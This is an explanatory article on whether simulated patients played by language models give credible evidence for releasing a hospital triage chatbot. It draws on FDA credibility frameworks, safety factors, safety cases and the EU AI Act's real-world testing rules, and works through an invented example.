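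In the next three steps, the manufacturer plans what evidence to collect, decides how rigorous each check should be, and argues in advance that the results would be sufficient. The FDA recommends asking for its comments before the work begins. The manufacturer then carries out the plan, judges whether the results are sufficient, and writes a report.

The guidance lists eight kinds of evidence, including tests for software bugs and comparisons with data from laboratory experiments, animals or patients. V&V 40 mainly assumes laboratory experiments, but engineers can't test a patient's decisions on a bench as they can an implant. For simulated patients, the most relevant evidence is a population-level comparison, which checks whether the simulated group as a whole resembles the real group, without matching individual patients.

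Each check has levels of rigour. For a laboratory comparison, the lowest level might be a single sample, the middle several, and the highest a statistically meaningful number. A medium risk can justify the middle level. No formula combines these levels into one score, and an FDA scientist acknowledged in the webinar that the final justification is "somewhat subjective sometimes". The framework therefore leaves the decision to judgement, but it requires the manufacturer to write down the reasons so that a reviewer can dispute them.

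The 2018 edition of V&V 40 is still current, though ASME (2026) now calls it VVUQ 40, adding "uncertainty quantification" to the name. A new companion report, *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), works through an example involving part of an artificial knee. The FDA finalized its guidance in November 2023. The guidance covers simulations based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. A language model that plays patients is therefore outside its scope, but the same reasoning can be applied to one.

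### One hospital chatbot, two decisions

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to tell patients recovering at home how urgently they need help. Design A asks several follow-up questions before it gives advice, and Design B answers immediately. Testers try each design on 10,000 simulated patients who have an emergency. With Design A, 20 patients (0.2 per cent) decide not to seek urgent care, and with Design B, 60 decide not to (0.6 per cent). The hospital will accept a rate of at most 0.5 per cent. All these numbers are invented.

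| Step | Choosing a design for a pilot | Releasing Design A without human trials |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which design leads to fewer missed emergencies? | Will patients miss at most 0.5% of emergencies? |
| Context of use | Simulation and nurses' opinions together; nurses will check every reply in the pilot | Simulation is the only evidence |
| Influence | Medium | High |
| Consequence of error | Low: the pilot starts with the worse design | High: patients may die |
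| Evidence needed | A small check that people would put the designs in the same order | Accurate forecasts of real rates, including for the patients most at risk |

The hospital can choose between the designs even if the figure of 0.2 per cent is wrong. If real patients missed emergencies ten times as often as simulated patients with both designs, the rates would be 2 and 6 per cent, and Design A would still be better. The order would reverse only if the simulation underestimated Design A's rate by a factor more than three times as large as the factor for Design B.

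The simulation could lead the hospital to choose the wrong design, because design A depends on patients' answers and a simulated patient may answer five questions when a real one would give up after two. The hospital could ask a few dozen volunteers to try both designs and see whether they finish the conversation. This test would be too small to measure a rate of 0.2 per cent, but it would check for the most likely cause of a wrong choice.

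To release a chatbot without human trials, the hospital needs an accurate estimate of the rate itself, so an error that affects both designs equally no longer cancels out. A true rate of 2 per cent would be four times the hospital's limit. The hospital has good reason to expect the simulation to underestimate the rate, since the simulated patients in the Oxford study did much better with chatbots than people did. It would need a record of accurate earlier forecasts for similar chatbots and patients, which a new project does not have.

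At the webinar, someone asked whether a manufacturer could support a device in the highest risk class entirely with simulations. FDA staff replied that this was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", and that combining real clinical data with simulated data would probably be easier.

Measuring the rate directly would also require a lot of data. By the rule of three, the hospital would have to observe 600 real emergencies without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.5 per cent. If one conversation in 50 involved an emergency, that would take about 30,000 conversations. Even if the true rate were 0.2 per cent, the chatbot would have only a 30 per cent chance of passing this test.

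Safety also depends on how many people the chatbot sends to hospital unnecessarily. A chatbot that sent everyone would miss no emergencies, but it would fill the emergency department with people who did not need to be there. The hospital therefore needs a second limit for unnecessary visits, and separate evidence that the simulation can predict them.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

A simpler way to allow for a simulation's errors is to assume that reality will be worse by a fixed multiple. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose this for organisations that run several AI agents together. If a failure occurs at rate *p* in the simulation, the organisation multiplies it by a safety factor *n* to estimate the rate in real use:

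estimated real rate = *p* × *n*

They recommend a small *n* for a well-validated simulation of a restricted setting and a large *n* for a complex setting, but they give no values. Some possible values come from OpenAI's replay study, whose forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average and about 21 at worst. The table applies these values to Design A.

| Safety factor | Estimated real rate | Missed per 10,000 emergencies |
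|---|---|---|
| 1 (simulation exactly right) | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1.75 (OpenAI's average error) | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2.5 (reaches the hospital's limit) | 0.5% | 50 |
| 21 (OpenAI's largest error) | 4.2% | 420 |

Design A passes with the average error but fails by a wide margin with the largest error. The decision therefore depends on whether the right factor is above or below 2.5, and the simulation contains no information about that.

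Only past comparisons between simulated and real rates can show how large a factor the hospital should allow for error in the simulation. If the hospital had 19 such comparisons from similar launches, it could use the largest gap among them as its factor, and the next launch would have about a one in 20 chance of exceeding it. With four comparisons, the chance would be one in five. With none, the hospital would have no data to constrain its choice and could pick whatever factor gives the answer it wants.

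Borrowing OpenAI's factors does not solve the problem, because they describe faults in a model's replies to real messages, while the hospital's figure depends on what simulated patients decide after reading the replies. OpenAI's forecasts were also sometimes too high, and a safety factor corrects only for forecasts that are too low.

Chance adds a further error. If 20 of 10,000 simulated patients miss an emergency, the simulation's long-run rate could plausibly be as high as 0.31 per cent. Multiplying that by 1.75 gives 0.54 per cent, which is over the limit. The hospital should therefore apply the factor to the upper end of the plausible range, not to the observed rate.

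This also helps when the simulation produces no failures. The formula does not work in that case, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. If 1,000 simulated patients all sought care, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.3 per cent. A factor of 1.75 would raise this to about 0.53 per cent, and a factor of 21 to 6.3 per cent. To stay within the hospital's limit with a factor of 21, the testers would need 12,600 simulated emergencies without a miss.

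More runs do not help if the simulation cannot produce the failure. If simulated patients always mention that their headache started suddenly, a million conversations will not show what happens when someone leaves this out. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately disrupting the simulation, for example by breaking a tool or adding a malfunctioning agent, instead of repeating ordinary conditions. The hospital could instruct some simulated patients to hide the most important symptom. This would show how the chatbot handles the omission, but not how often real patients leave the symptom out.

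### Simulation in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer makes an overall claim, such as "this chatbot is safe enough for patients recovering at home", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the hospital, the smaller claims might be that patients will miss at most 0.5 per cent of emergencies, that staff will notice if the rate rises, and that staff can switch the chatbot off quickly.

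The simulation is evidence about the claim on missed emergencies only if simulated patients behave enough like real ones. A safety case should state this assumption and give evidence for it, such as the credibility report from the FDA's final step. A reviewer can then accept the results of all 10,000 conversations but still reject the conclusion because they doubt the assumption.

As with benchmarks, drawing a conclusion from a failure takes less evidence than drawing one from a success. If the chatbot tells one simulated patient with a heart attack to rest, and a doctor confirms that a real patient might write the same message, that disproves the claim that the chatbot always recognises heart attacks.

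The hospital can also make a weaker claim that its evidence supports. It might limit the first release to 200 patients, who would have a nurse's telephone number and receive a call each day. The simulation would then support the claim that the chatbot is ready for a supervised pilot, and the pilot would provide evidence for a wider release. Reid and colleagues recommend moving in stages like these, from simple simulations to isolated tests, then a pilot, then monitored use, and investigating whenever one stage contradicts the last. They point out that close supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear once the supervisors leave. The daily calls might catch emergencies that the chatbot missed, so the hospital should count those as chatbot failures even if the patients come to no harm.

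A safety case also applies only to the system the developer tested. Reid and colleagues treat an agent with reworded instructions or a new tool as effectively a different agent. If the supplier updates the hospital's language model, the hospital has to repeat at least part of the simulation.

### What American rules ask for

No AI-specific standard yet specifies how closely simulated users must match real ones before a developer can rely on them. The closest American documents address related questions.

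The FDA has adapted V&V 40 for one area of AI, models that produce evidence about drugs, for example by predicting how a medicine moves through the body. The draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), has seven steps, and the first three again cover the question, the context of use and the model risk. It does not address simulated users who test an AI product. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, when Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) referred to it.

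The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, in which a device would have to pass benchmarks and then a "clinical confirmation". Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarks may miss problems with users, workflow or particular groups of patients. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists five forms of confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

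- testing on past inputs from real patients
- "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a working clinic but does not affect care
- conversations with trained actors who play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a study that follows new patients.

This list does not include patients played by language models, although the paper allows artificial data to supplement past inputs where real data are scarce. Shadow deployment would share a weakness with replayed conversations, because patients could not react to chatbot replies they never saw.

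Not every device would need a study with new patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the evidence needed would depend on the device's intended use and risk. It adds that the FDA is considering whether products used directly by patients carry more risk, because patients may be less able to recognise a bad answer. That higher risk would be a reason not to release the hospital's chatbot based on simulation alone.

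The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get such devices approved, strongly favours this, arguing that monitoring detects failures that no earlier study could predict. But monitoring detects a missed emergency only after a patient has had one. Lenz adds that the FDA has raised this kind of trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

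None of this is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is explicitly neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and according to Covington, formal policy could take months or years.

### Testing on people under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* allows companies to test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, before putting them on the market. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products and AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage. The company needs a written plan that covers the test's aims, methods, participants, duration and monitoring. It must also protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, who would make up a large share of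 a hospital's patients.

*Article 61*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires participants to give informed consent before the test. This protects them but makes the test slightly less realistic because they, like the London doctors, know that the system is unproven.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests for additional regulated products, including vehicles and aircraft. The amendment also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

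These articles regulate how a company may test on people, but they do not specify when a simulation is accurate enough to replace such a test. A company that uses only simulated patients needs no consent forms or real-world testing plan, so simulation is easier even when the decision requires evidence from people.
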